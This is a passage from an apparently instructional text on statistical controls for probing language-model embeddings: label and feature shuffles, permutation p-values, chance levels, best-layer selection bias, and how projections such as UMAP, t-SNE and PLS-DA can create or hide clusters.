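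In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran this control alongside one with fixed random labels. They had language models reason step by step through questions and saved the internal state at each token of the reasoning. They copied each state into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the second run now gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear probe to predict a state's label.

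States from early in the reasoning recover more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well from a state's position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's recovery rate the same. The scores below, averaged over 25 tasks, are the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

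| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

A score of about 0.6 with fixed random labels shows that a probe can read position from the states to some extent. The within-position scores show that this ability raises the score on the real task only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing, so position explains little of the probe's success. The one clear exception among the 50 combinations of task and model was Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe scored 0.524 with the true labels, slightly below its score with fixed random labels.

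This control rules out only position as an explanation for a high score. Questions also differ in difficulty, and some may have recovering states nearly everywhere. Shuffling labels among states at the same position mixes labels from different questions, which breaks any link between the label and the question's difficulty. Mehrafarin and Konstas used different questions for training and testing, but a probe might still recognise an easy question that it hasn't seen. Such a probe would score high with true labels and low with shuffled ones.

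A researcher can also match on several variables at once. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the output vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each token in the model's vocabulary has one output vector, which the model uses to calculate the probability that the token comes next. They trained probes on these vectors to pick out the tokens in each of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. Because common, short or capitalised words might have distinctive vectors whatever they mean, they sorted the tokens into bins by frequency, length, size of the vector, type of characters and a few similar features, and shuffled the category labels only within bins. They also compared each category with random sets of tokens from the same bins.

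The precaution was justified because, early in training, a probe given only these surface features predicted some categories well. The real probes for 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both kinds of random result by step 512 of 143,000, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

The bins didn't match on the underlying word, although the vocabulary contains variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog". For 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category, a variant had been in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the probe for one category, nouns for relations, scored exactly 0.5 at every checkpoint. Its earlier success had come entirely from variants, but it had still beaten the shuffled labels because the shuffle broke that shortcut along with everything else.

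Matching by length fails if the long pairs are exactly the functional ones, because shuffling within length groups then leaves every functional label in place. That dataset cannot separate "functional" from "long", and the only remedy is to collect pairs that are one but not the other. Very fine groups cause a similar problem, because the label in a group of one cannot be shuffled. Counting how many labels can change before running the control would reveal both problems.

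Length and the typical word form of the original ConceptNet relation are obvious variables to match on when shuffling labels for concept pairs. A stricter version matches on one of the two words, so labels move only among pairs that share that word.

### Shuffling features within each class

The last design shuffles the embedding values within each class and keeps the labels fixed. Ojala and Garriga proposed it as a second test alongside the ordinary label shuffle. For one class, such as the taxonomic pairs, the researcher shuffles the first number of each embedding among the pairs, then shuffles the second number in a new random order, and so on through all 768. The researcher then repeats this separately for each of the other classes.

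Shuffling each dimension separately within each class leaves the class with the same values in that dimension. If the taxonomic pairs had high values in dimension 12, they still do. The shuffle removes any connection between dimensions within a class. The null hypothesis is that the dimensions are independent of one another within each class, and rejecting it means that the classifier performed better by using dimensions in combination.

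A within-class shuffle is useful for studying relations because it separates what two features predict together from what each predicts alone. Suppose one number is 1 if the first word names a living thing and 0 otherwise, and a second number encodes the same thing for the second word. The label is "same" if the numbers agree and "different" if they don't. In both classes, each number is 1 half the time, so neither predicts the label alone, but a classifier that combines them gets every pair right. After a within-class shuffle, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common in both classes, and accuracy falls to 50%. A label shuffle would also reduce accuracy to 50%, but it would do the same if a single feature predicted the label perfectly.

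Real embeddings don't have one number per word. Each of BERT's 768 dimensions can mix information about both members of a pair, so a dependence between dimensions needn't be a dependence between words. Even a linear probe, which can't solve the "same or different" problem, can benefit from combining dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes' weights pointed in quite a different direction from the difference between the two classes, with a median cosine of about 0.3 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. One reason, they explain, is that a probe may give weight to a dimension only because it helps cancel noise in another. Ojala and Garriga's test would detect this cancelling, which has nothing to do with relations.

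Accuracy can also be higher on the shuffled data than on the real data. This can happen when many dimensions are noisy copies of one another, because shuffling them separately makes their errors independent, and a probe can then average the errors out. The test is therefore informative about how a probe uses an embedding, but shuffling whole words within a class gives better evidence about relations than shuffling single dimensions.

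The choice depends on which explanation the researcher wants to exclude.

| What to shuffle | What it preserves | What it breaks | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, freely among all examples (or whole embeddings) | The embeddings and the label frequencies | Every link between labels and embeddings, relational or not | Luck, label frequencies, and faults that raise the score on any labels |
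| Labels, with one random label per word | The consistency of each word's label, so memorising still works | Links between a word's label and its meaning or context | Rote memorising of words, if the control score is low |
| Labels, only within matched groups | The link between the label and the matched variable | All other links between labels and embeddings | The matched variable as the whole explanation |
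| Features, within each class | The labels and each dimension's values in each class | Dependence between dimensions within a class | That the probe gains nothing by combining dimensions |

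## Running the shuffle and comparing accuracy with chance

The control repeats the original analysis many times and changes only the labels. For a free shuffle, the steps are as follows.

1. Fix the split into training and test pairs, the layer, the type of probe and its settings. With a frozen model, compute the embeddings once and store them.
2. Train the probe on the true labels and record its accuracy on the held-out pairs.
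3. Shuffle the training labels among the training pairs and the test labels among the test pairs. This keeps the number of each label the same in both parts.
4. Train a new probe on the shuffled training labels. Start from scratch, so that it keeps nothing from the true labels.
5. Score the new probe on the held-out pairs, using their shuffled labels.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 B times with a fresh shuffle each time, then compare the real score with the B shuffled scores.

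Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and score the probe on the true test labels. If the labels are equally common, the average accuracy is still at chance, but single scores can vary widely when the embeddings form tight groups. Suppose the three relations form three compact clusters, as they might in a fine-tuned model. After a shuffle, each cluster contains the three labels in nearly equal numbers, and the probe may give the whole cluster whichever label is slightly more common there. It then gets entire clusters right or wrong on the true test labels, so its accuracy could be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Shuffling the test labels as well prevents this, because about a third of each cluster then matches whatever label the probe gives it.

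For a claim about a fine-tuned model, step 4 means fine-tuning the original BERT again for every shuffle. Devlin and colleagues report that each run takes at most an hour on a Cloud TPU, so 99 shuffles would take up to about four days. A logistic regression probe on a few thousand stored embeddings takes far less time to train, so running only a handful of shuffles is rarely justified.

### The p-value and the added 1

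The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the true labels are one more random arrangement. The real score is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). The added 1s count the real score as part of its own null distribution. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the equivalent point that the plain fraction becomes exact for suitable thresholds when the list of shuffles includes the unshuffled arrangement. A shuffle that ties with the real score counts against it, which matters with small test sets, where accuracy can take only a few values.

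The p-value calculation should add 1 to both the number of shuffles and the count of shuffled scores that reach the real score. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the 1 makes false positives more common. Suppose a researcher runs 20 shuffles, divides the count by 20 and accepts any result up to 0.05. The real score then passes if at most one shuffled score reaches it. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%.

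The plain fraction can also give a p-value of exactly zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

With the 1 included, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be.

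| Shuffles (B) | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 500 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |

With 20 shuffles, the p-value can fall just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if none of the shuffles matches the real score, so 20 are too few for a paper that tests several models or relations. In a related test, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared the effect of deleting a probe's direction from a model with the effect of deleting random directions. Jiang made eight such comparisons, using 500 random directions and then Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 8/501, or 0.016. With 20 random directions it would have been 8/21, or 0.38, and no result could have met the 0.05 threshold.

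A p-value estimated from random shuffles is also slightly uncertain. If the true value is 0.04, an estimate from 100 shuffles has a standard deviation of about 0.02 and could easily fall on either side of 0.05. With 1,000 shuffles, the standard deviation is about 0.006. Results near the threshold therefore need more shuffles than results far from it.

### What chance looks like in the BERT case

Gawin gives no exact accuracy for the shuffled labels, but a simple calculation shows roughly where it should have landed.

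Suppose a probe has learned nothing, so that it is right on each test pair with probability 1/3, independently of the others. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of accuracy on n test pairs is

√((1/3 × 2/3) / n).

For n = 1,080, the standard deviation is 0.0143, or about 1.4 percentage points. About 19 shuffles in 20 should score within 1.96 standard deviations of chance, between 30.5% and 36.1%. The frozen model's 79% is about 32 standard deviations above chance. Luck can't plausibly explain that gap, and running 1,000 shuffles wouldn't change the conclusion.

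With a test set of 60 pairs, the standard deviation is 6.1 points, and the same range runs from 21% to 45%. A score of 79% would still stand out, at 7.5 standard deviations above chance, but 45% would not. On 1,080 pairs, 45% is eight standard deviations above chance, while on 60 pairs a probe that has learned nothing scores at least 45% about 4% of the time.

A published control agrees well with the formula. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes to tell whether the documents given to a language model were enough to answer a question, were insufficient, or contradicted each other. On the true labels, the probes for 16 models scored between 69% and 91%. When Huq and colleagues shuffled the labels, the average accuracy was 33.2% ± 1.3%. For their test set of 1,435 examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage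 points.

They conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels and don't simply separate arbitrary classes. That is a fair reading, and another of their baselines suggests that superficial wording doesn't explain the result. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the question and documents, and not the model's internal states, scored just 0.356.

### Dependent examples and cross-validation

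The binomial formula treats every test pair as a separate trial. That is often too optimistic. If a researcher puts each of 360 concept pairs into three carrier sentences, the test set has 1,080 examples, but the probe will tend to get all three copies of a pair right or all three wrong. In the extreme case, there are really only 360 trials, and the standard deviation is 2.5 points, not 1.4. For groups of m examples whose results have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of

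1 + (m − 1)r.

Pairs that share a word can be correlated too. If the probe misjudges "car", it may get every pair with "car" in it wrong.

A free shuffle doesn't reveal this problem. It gives the three copies of a pair unrelated labels, so the probe's matches with those labels behave like 1,080 separate trials, even though its answers to the three copies aren't independent. The spread of the shuffled scores is therefore too narrow. Giving all copies of a pair the same label, which exchangeability requires anyway, widens the spread to the correct value without any formula.

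Dependence can also narrow the spread. Huq and colleagues used each question three times, once for each label. A probe that recognised only the question would give the same answer all three times and be right exactly once, so its accuracy on the true labels would be one third with no spread.

Cross-validation creates a different kind of dependence. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts and trains five probes, testing each on one part after training it on the other four. Any two probes share three quarters of their training data, and each example used to test one probe helps train the other four. The five scores are therefore not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by √5 can understate the uncertainty of their average. Repeating the procedure with ten different divisions gives 50 scores, but these are not independent either, because they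 all come from the same data.

Shuffling accounts for the overlap between training sets in cross-validation. For each of B shuffles, the researcher runs the entire cross-validation on the shuffled labels and records the average accuracy. The researcher then compares the real average with the B shuffled averages, which involve the same overlaps.

### Why training accuracy is no use

All these comparisons need held-out accuracy, because a linear probe on 768 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 769 training examples. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows what happens for larger training sets.

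Take N points in d dimensions, in general position (meaning that no unlucky alignments occur), and label each one by tossing a fair coin. Cover's result implies that the probability that some flat boundary separates the two labels perfectly is

P(N, d) = (1 / 2^(N−1)) × the sum of C(N−1, k) for k from 0 to d,

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. This is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes the result easy to work with.

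For 1,000 points in BERT's 768 dimensions, the relevant probability is that of getting 768 heads or fewer in 999 coin tosses. The average is about 500 heads with a standard deviation of 16, so this practically always happens. A linear probe can therefore fit 1,000 coin-toss labels without error.

Gawin's training set has 2,520 points, which gives 2,519 tosses and about 1,260 heads on average. The probability of getting 768 or fewer heads is below one in 10^80, so a perfect fit almost never exists. With fewer points the probability rises, reaching exactly one half at 1,538 points, which is twice the number of weights including the constant.

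Training accuracy is still unreliable for larger datasets. With 2,520 points and two random labels, an unregularised linear probe fitted by least squares would classify roughly 75% of its training examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gawin's task has three labels, so the exact figures differ, but the problem is the same. Training accuracy on shuffled labels measures the probe's flexibility, so the chance level doesn't apply to it.

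### Chance is not always one over the number of labels

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33% only if the labels are equally common and no information left after the shuffle helps to predict them.

Suppose that 70% of pairs are taxonomic, 15% mereological and 15% functional. A strongly regularised probe trained on shuffled labels almost always predicts "taxonomic", so it scores about 70%. A more flexible probe fits the noise and predicts the three classes in roughly their training proportions, so it scores about 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%. The shuffled score therefore depends on the probe as well as on the labels. If the flexible probe scores 65% on the true labels, it is well above its shuffled score but below the 70% from always predicting "taxonomic". A paper with unequal classes should report both the shuffled-label score and the score from always predicting the most common class.

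Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on each class, avoids much of this trouble. With three classes, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other two, or 33% overall. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, used balanced accuracy to measure how well a classifier could tell human answers from GPT-4's and GPT-5's by features such as length and punctuation. They took the chance level from the average of 1,000 shuffles rather than assuming it was 50%.

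Position can also raise the chance level. Jiang trained small sequence models on three artificial tasks and probed them at every position in the input. In one task, the label is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. Guessing at random among these 11 labels would give 9.1% accuracy, but guessing from position alone can do better because position narrows the possible labels. For example, one bracket is always open after the first step, and the number open is odd after every odd number of steps.

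Jiang's control moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so each label kept its position in the sequence. Probes trained on the shuffled labels could therefore still use position to predict them.

| Task | Number of labels | One over the number of labels | Best score from position alone | Range of average shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string of bits | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% |
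| Open brackets | 11 | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% |
| Running product of permutations | 6 | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% |

The 24% score on the bracket task is exactly what position can explain, although a reader who expected 9% would take it for a serious leak. The baseline comes from the shuffled scores themselves, as it does with shuffles within matched groups.

### Choosing the best layer

The smaller version of BERT produces 13 sets of embeddings, one from the input layer and one from each of the 12 layers after it. Many researchers probe all 13 and report the highest score, which is more likely to be high by chance than the score from a single set chosen in advance.

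In the 60-pair test, a probe that has learned nothing reaches 45% accuracy about 4% of the time. If the 13 layers gave independent scores, at least one would reach 45% about 41% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 4%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that searching through many components can produce significant correlations even in a BERT with random weights. (The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people.) The paper correlates many components of each layer's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the 0.05 threshold, as some will in any large enough search. According to the paper, they would probably not survive a correction for the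 number of tests.

A shuffled control must go through the same selection as the real analysis, such as choosing the best layer. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, show how much this can matter. They probed four language models for whether a medical statement was correct, with each statement written in four styles, such as textbook prose and clinical notes. They used AUROC, the same ranking score that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, where guessing gives 0.5. They probed every second layer and reported the best one for each model and style.

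With true labels, the best layer scored between 0.71 and 0.77. With shuffled training labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, which Mishra and colleagues cite as confirmation that the probe reads correctness. But this compares a best layer with an average. In their appendix, the best layer under shuffled labels scored between 0.497 and 0.622 across the 16 combinations of model and style, with an average of about 0.56. The conclusion holds because the probes still do better on true labels, but the lowest true-label score is only 0.09 above the highest shuffled-label score, much less than the comparison with 0.488 suggests.

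Selection may not be the only reason for the 0.622, because they shuffled only the training labels, which can widen the spread for the reason given earlier. The lowest value, 0.497, was the best layer's score for that model and style, so every layer they probed scored below 0.5. If the layers were independent, this would be about as unlikely as getting tails on more than a dozen coin tosses in a row. Scores from different layers under one shuffle evidently rise and fall together, so averaging over layers is no substitute for running more shuffles.

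The remedy is to repeat the choice of layer inside every shuffle. For each shuffle, the researcher trains a probe on every layer with the same shuffled labels and keeps only the highest score. Here are invented results for three layers and four shuffles, given as the number of correct answers on 60 test pairs.

| Labels | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 23 | 27 | 24 | 27 |
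| Shuffle 1 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Shuffle 2 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 27 |
| Shuffle 3 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Shuffle 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 28 |

Layer 8 has the highest score with the true labels, 27. The correct comparison is with the last column, where two of the four shuffles reach 27, so p = 3/5. Comparing 27 only with the shuffled scores for layer 8, none of which reaches it, would wrongly give p = 1/5, the lowest value that four shuffles allow.

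Any other choice that depends on the scores also belongs inside the loop, including the type of probe and the strength of regularisation on its weights.

A cleaner design is to select the layer on a separate validation set and use the test set only once. Huq and colleagues did this, using 10% of their questions for validation and 20% for testing. The selected layer's test score is then free of selection bias, as are the shuffled scores if the layer for each shuffle is selected the same way.

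When several layers tie for the highest accuracy, the researcher should use a fixed rule to choose between them. Jiang found that probes on the bracket task reached exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer changed with the random seed. In one model, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by a relative 12% to 14% at one of the tied layers and had no effect on it at the other. Jiang chose the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. The choice between tied layers doesn't affect the p-value for accuracy, but it affects anything the researcher later measures at the chosen layer.

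### Country borders, and shuffles for regression

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) made early use of the free shuffle on a relation in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They trained a probe on the embeddings of pairs of countries to predict whether the two share a border. They shuffled the answers ten times and averaged the results. For BERT, GPT-2 and four other models, accuracy was 81–87% on the true answers and 49–52% on the shuffled ones.

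The paper cites Hewitt and Liang and calls the difference selectivity, but it used a free shuffle, which can't measure how much the probe memorised about single countries. Ten shuffles also can't give a p-value below 1/11, and the paper reports their average but not their spread. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for a gap of about 30 points. Calculating an exact probability would need some care, because pairs that share a country, such as France-Spain and France-Italy, aren't independent.

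The same paper extends the control to numerical predictions. Liétard and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities and countries, and also their populations. Accuracy doesn't apply to such targets, so they shuffled the numbers among the places and defined

probe error reduction = 1 − (error with true targets / error with shuffled targets).

A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the true targets were no easier to predict than shuffled ones, and a negative value means they were harder. For city coordinates, the older word-embedding model Word2Vec reached 0.67 with a small neural network as the probe, so its error was a third of the control error. Across the models, the average error was still about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is often good enough to find the right continent but not the right country.

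The ratio needs careful reading because it depends on the error with the true labels and the error with shuffled ones. Word2Vec scored −0.24 for the populations of countries with a linear probe, which means that its error was 24% larger with the true populations than with shuffled ones. GPT-2 scored highest in the same comparison, at 0.37, although its error on the true populations was the largest of any model. Its even larger error on the shuffled populations inflated the ratio.

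Comparing a regression probe with one trained on shuffled targets can exaggerate what it has learned, because regression errors have no upper limit. A classifier trained on shuffled labels usually does no worse than guessing, but a regression probe trained on shuffled numbers can do much worse. Suppose the error is 80 with true targets, 160 with shuffled targets, and 100 when always predicting the average. The probe's error is 50% lower than with shuffled targets, but only 20% lower than the constant prediction's. Papers should report all three errors next to the ratio.

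### When the control misses chance

A single shuffled score of 36.5% in the BERT case would not be a concern, because about one shuffle in 20 should fall outside the range from 30.5% to 36.1%. The average of many shuffles is a much more sensitive check. For 100 shuffles, the average has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, compared with 1.4 points for a single shuffle, so an average of 35% would be more than ten standard deviations above chance.

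If the average score on shuffled labels is well above the expected level, the researcher has usually set the chance level too low or made a mistake in the procedure. The chance level can be too low if it doesn't account for unequal classes, position or the choice of the best layer. The procedure may have trained the probe on some of the test examples, or the code may have shuffled one copy of the labels and used another. Using the shuffled test labels to choose features also raises the score. The researcher can narrow down the cause by replacing the embeddings with random numbers. If the score stays high, it doesn't come from the embeddings.

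A real result can still be useful when it exceeds a high control score, but at most the difference between the two scores can count as evidence that the model learned the relation. Any fault in the code has to be fixed before anyone interprets either score.

A probe that has learned only which label is most common in its training set can average well below chance. Suppose a researcher has 1,200 pairs of each relation and tests one pair at a time, training on all the others. When the test pair is functional, the training set contains 1,199 functional pairs and 1,200 of each other relation, so the probe never predicts "functional". The same thing happens for every pair, so its accuracy is 0%. Larger test sets weaken the effect, but it remains whenever a surplus of one label in the training set means a shortage of it in the test set. Keeping the class proportions equal in the training and test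 sets, as in step 3 of the procedure, removes it.

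## Reading the embedding projection

Papers often show a two-dimensional plot with no visible groups next to the chance-level accuracy on shuffled labels. Whether the plot adds any evidence to the accuracy result depends on how the labels could have affected the positions of the points. Labels can affect them through the projection method or the model's training, but in the most common design they can't affect them at all.

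### Plots that never use the labels

Principal component analysis and standard UMAP compute positions from the embeddings alone. If the model is frozen, shuffling the labels changes neither the embeddings nor the positions, so the researcher gets the same plot with the colours reassigned.

Suppose the plot has a tight cluster of 100 points, all labelled taxonomic. If we shuffle three equally common labels across the plot, the cluster will contain about 33 points of each colour, give or take 5. It keeps its exact shape but no longer matches a colour. Shuffling would mix the colours of any cluster in any dataset, whatever caused the cluster, so the mixed colours add no evidence. This applies to the control plot in the BERT study if BERT stayed frozen.

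UMAP uses random numbers, so running it again for the control can change the layout. A reader might then mistake a difference between two runs for an effect of the labels. Computing the positions once and colouring them twice, first by the real labels and then by the randomised ones, avoids this problem.

### Plots that use the labels

Some projection methods take the labels as input. Linear discriminant analysis finds directions along which the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) finds directions along which the data have the highest covariance with the labels. With enough dimensions, both can find such directions even for meaningless labels.

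Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *So you think you can PLS-DA?* using random points with random labels. They tested 0.5, 2, 20 and 200 dimensions per point. As this ratio rose, the two classes moved further apart in the plots, and PLS-DA separated them perfectly once there were at least two dimensions per point. The cross-validated error rates were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 respectively, so the directions were useless for classifying new points.

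Shuffled labels can produce what most readers would call excellent clustering even when a dataset has more points than dimensions. Suppose a researcher applies linear discriminant analysis to 1,080 BERT embeddings with three shuffled labels. By chance alone, about 768/1,079, or 71%, of the variance along each of the two plotted axes would lie between the classes. The class centres would be almost four standard deviations apart, and about 95% of the points would be closest to the centre of their own class.

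UMAP's standard software also accepts labels as an optional input. If given labels, it weakens the links between neighbours whose labels differ. If each point has 15 neighbours and the labels are random, about five neighbours share its label. The links to those neighbours keep their full strength and can pull the points into one island per label. Anyone checking a paper's code should look for labels in the call to UMAP.

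When a projection is fitted using the labels, as in PLS-DA, a plot made with shuffled labels is a useful check. If it looks as well grouped as the real plot, the grouping in the real plot is not evidence that the model has learned the relation. It is better to fit the projection on the training pairs and plot only held-out pairs. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues consider cross-validation important for PLS-DA even if the researcher only wants a picture.

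### Models fine-tuned on shuffled labels

Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so the labels can affect a plot even if the projection method doesn't use them. A large network can also learn labels unrelated to the inputs.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. Using the same settings as with the true labels, the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. A larger version reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories. Regularisation does not reliably prevent this. With weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels,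 although weight decay did stop the AlexNet network from fitting them on CIFAR-10.

BERT has 110 million parameters and Gawin's training set has 2,520 concept pairs, so BERT should have ample capacity to memorise shuffled labels. Memorising them takes time because random labels follow no general rule. Zhang and colleagues found that fitting began only after several passes through the data. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes for fine-tuning BERT, which may be too few. The labels must also stay fixed throughout training. When *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reshuffled random labels on every pass, accuracy on them stayed at chance even on the training set. A control that reshuffles labels during training therefore can't reveal memorisation.

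When a network trains long past the point of zero training errors, its last-layer embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) also found it with completely random CIFAR-10 labels. Networks that were wide enough memorised the labels without error, and their embeddings of the ten random classes were as far apart as the geometry allows. A projection of those training points would show ten neat clusters that don't correspond to any real categories.

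Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, used UMAP to project the embeddings of an image network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with half the labels shuffled. When test accuracy was highest, the images with shuffled labels still grouped by their true classes. By the end of training they grouped by their random labels, and the true classes were no longer separable. This change happened only in the late layers, while in the early layers images still grouped by what they showed. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, also found memorisation only in the last layers when they trained networks on random labels and fitted simple classifiers to each layer. A paper should therefore state which layer it plotted and how long training lasted.

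Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) studied text classification with BERT and other language models. It trained probes to recover either the original label of a mislabelled example or its noisy one. On some tasks, the original label was easier to recover in earlier layers and the noisy label in later ones. The layer where the noisy label became easier to recover varied widely between tasks, so BERT's last layer may not behave exactly like an image network's.

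### Held-out pairs from two fine-tuned models

Even with true labels, training points make classes look better separated than they are on new data. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the spread within each class relative to the spread between classes collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. They also point out that test points could in principle collapse into tight clusters but land in the wrong ones. Clear clusters are therefore weak evidence unless they match the labels of held-out points.

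The informative comparison is between plots of held-out pairs from two copies of BERT fine-tuned with the same settings, one on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels.

| Labels used in fine-tuning | Points plotted | Colours | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Training pairs | True labels | Tight groups |
| True | Held-out pairs | True labels | Looser groups, if the learned structure extends to new pairs |
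| Shuffled | Training pairs | Shuffled labels | Groups, if BERT memorised the labels |
| Shuffled | Held-out pairs | Shuffled labels | No groups |
| Shuffled | Held-out pairs | True labels | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because training on random labels doesn't necessarily erase what a network could already distinguish. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on entirely random labels, and these networks scored at chance on test images. They used the true labels to compute a subspace for each class at an internal layer, then assigned each test image to the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with the image's embedding. This recovered the true class of 95% of handwritten digits and 69% of clothing photographs, but only 4% of CIFAR-100 images, where guessing gives 1%. Digits are easy to tell apart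 from their pixels alone, so the 95% may mostly reflect information that training never removed. Training on random labels can also teach a network about its inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that, under certain assumptions, first-layer weights align with the principal components of the data, and found that this can speed up later training on new images.

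Held-out concept pairs might show some grouping by true relation even after fine-tuning on shuffled labels. If they group as well as they do after fine-tuning on true labels, the true labels can't have created the groups.

Stopping training when validation accuracy no longer improves can spoil the comparison, because the shuffled run may end almost at once, and its plot will then be close to the frozen model's. Both runs should have the same fixed number of steps. The researcher should also report training accuracy on the shuffled labels, because a mixed plot means something different if BERT never learned them.

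### How UMAP creates and hides groups

UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then places the points in the plane and moves them step by step, with linked points attracting each other and all points repelling each other. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that UMAP's attraction is stronger than that of t-SNE, an older related method, which makes UMAP's clusters tighter and more pronounced. Distances between clusters in the plot don't reliably reflect distances in the original space.

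Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how badly a plot can mislead. They proved that for t-SNE the same perfectly clustered plot can come from data with strong clusters or from data with almost none. The reason is simple. t-SNE gives each neighbour at distance d a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and then rescales each point's weights to add up to 1. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies every weight by exp(−C / 2σ²), and the rescaling cancels this factor. So if all squared distances grow from between 1 and 4 to between 1,001 and 1,004, the points are practically equidistant but the plot stays the same.

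UMAP doesn't have this exact property, but it behaved similarly in their experiments. They took measurements of 2,638 single cells and built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters, and the two UMAP plots looked alike except for the positions of the clusters. They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and UMAP produced very different plots depending on the changes. Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal, so plots of embeddings are at some risk of the same problem.

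Real groups can also disappear from a projection. Bergam and colleagues took data with two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. This destroyed the clusters in a t-SNE plot, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most other points. UMAP was less sensitive, though several such points could distort its clusters. The researchers also ran t-SNE on 2,225 BBC news articles represented by RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Adding central points equal to about 10% of the number of articles halved the plot's score for grouping by topic.

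Principal component analysis can also hide groups when the first two components contain little of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. UMAP and t-SNE showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, but the first two principal components, which contained less than 7% of the variance, showed no useful structure.

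A class can also break into pieces. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a UMAP plot of fibre tracts in which one large class formed several sub-clusters. Few neighbour links joined the members of that class, so the break was present before UMAP laid out the plot. Another run with the same default settings gave a different picture. The two islands of functional pairs in Gawin's plot of the fine-tuned model could come from missing neighbour links or from variation between runs. Running UMAP with several seeds and counting the links between the islands would help show which.

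A reader needs the following details to judge or repeat a plot.

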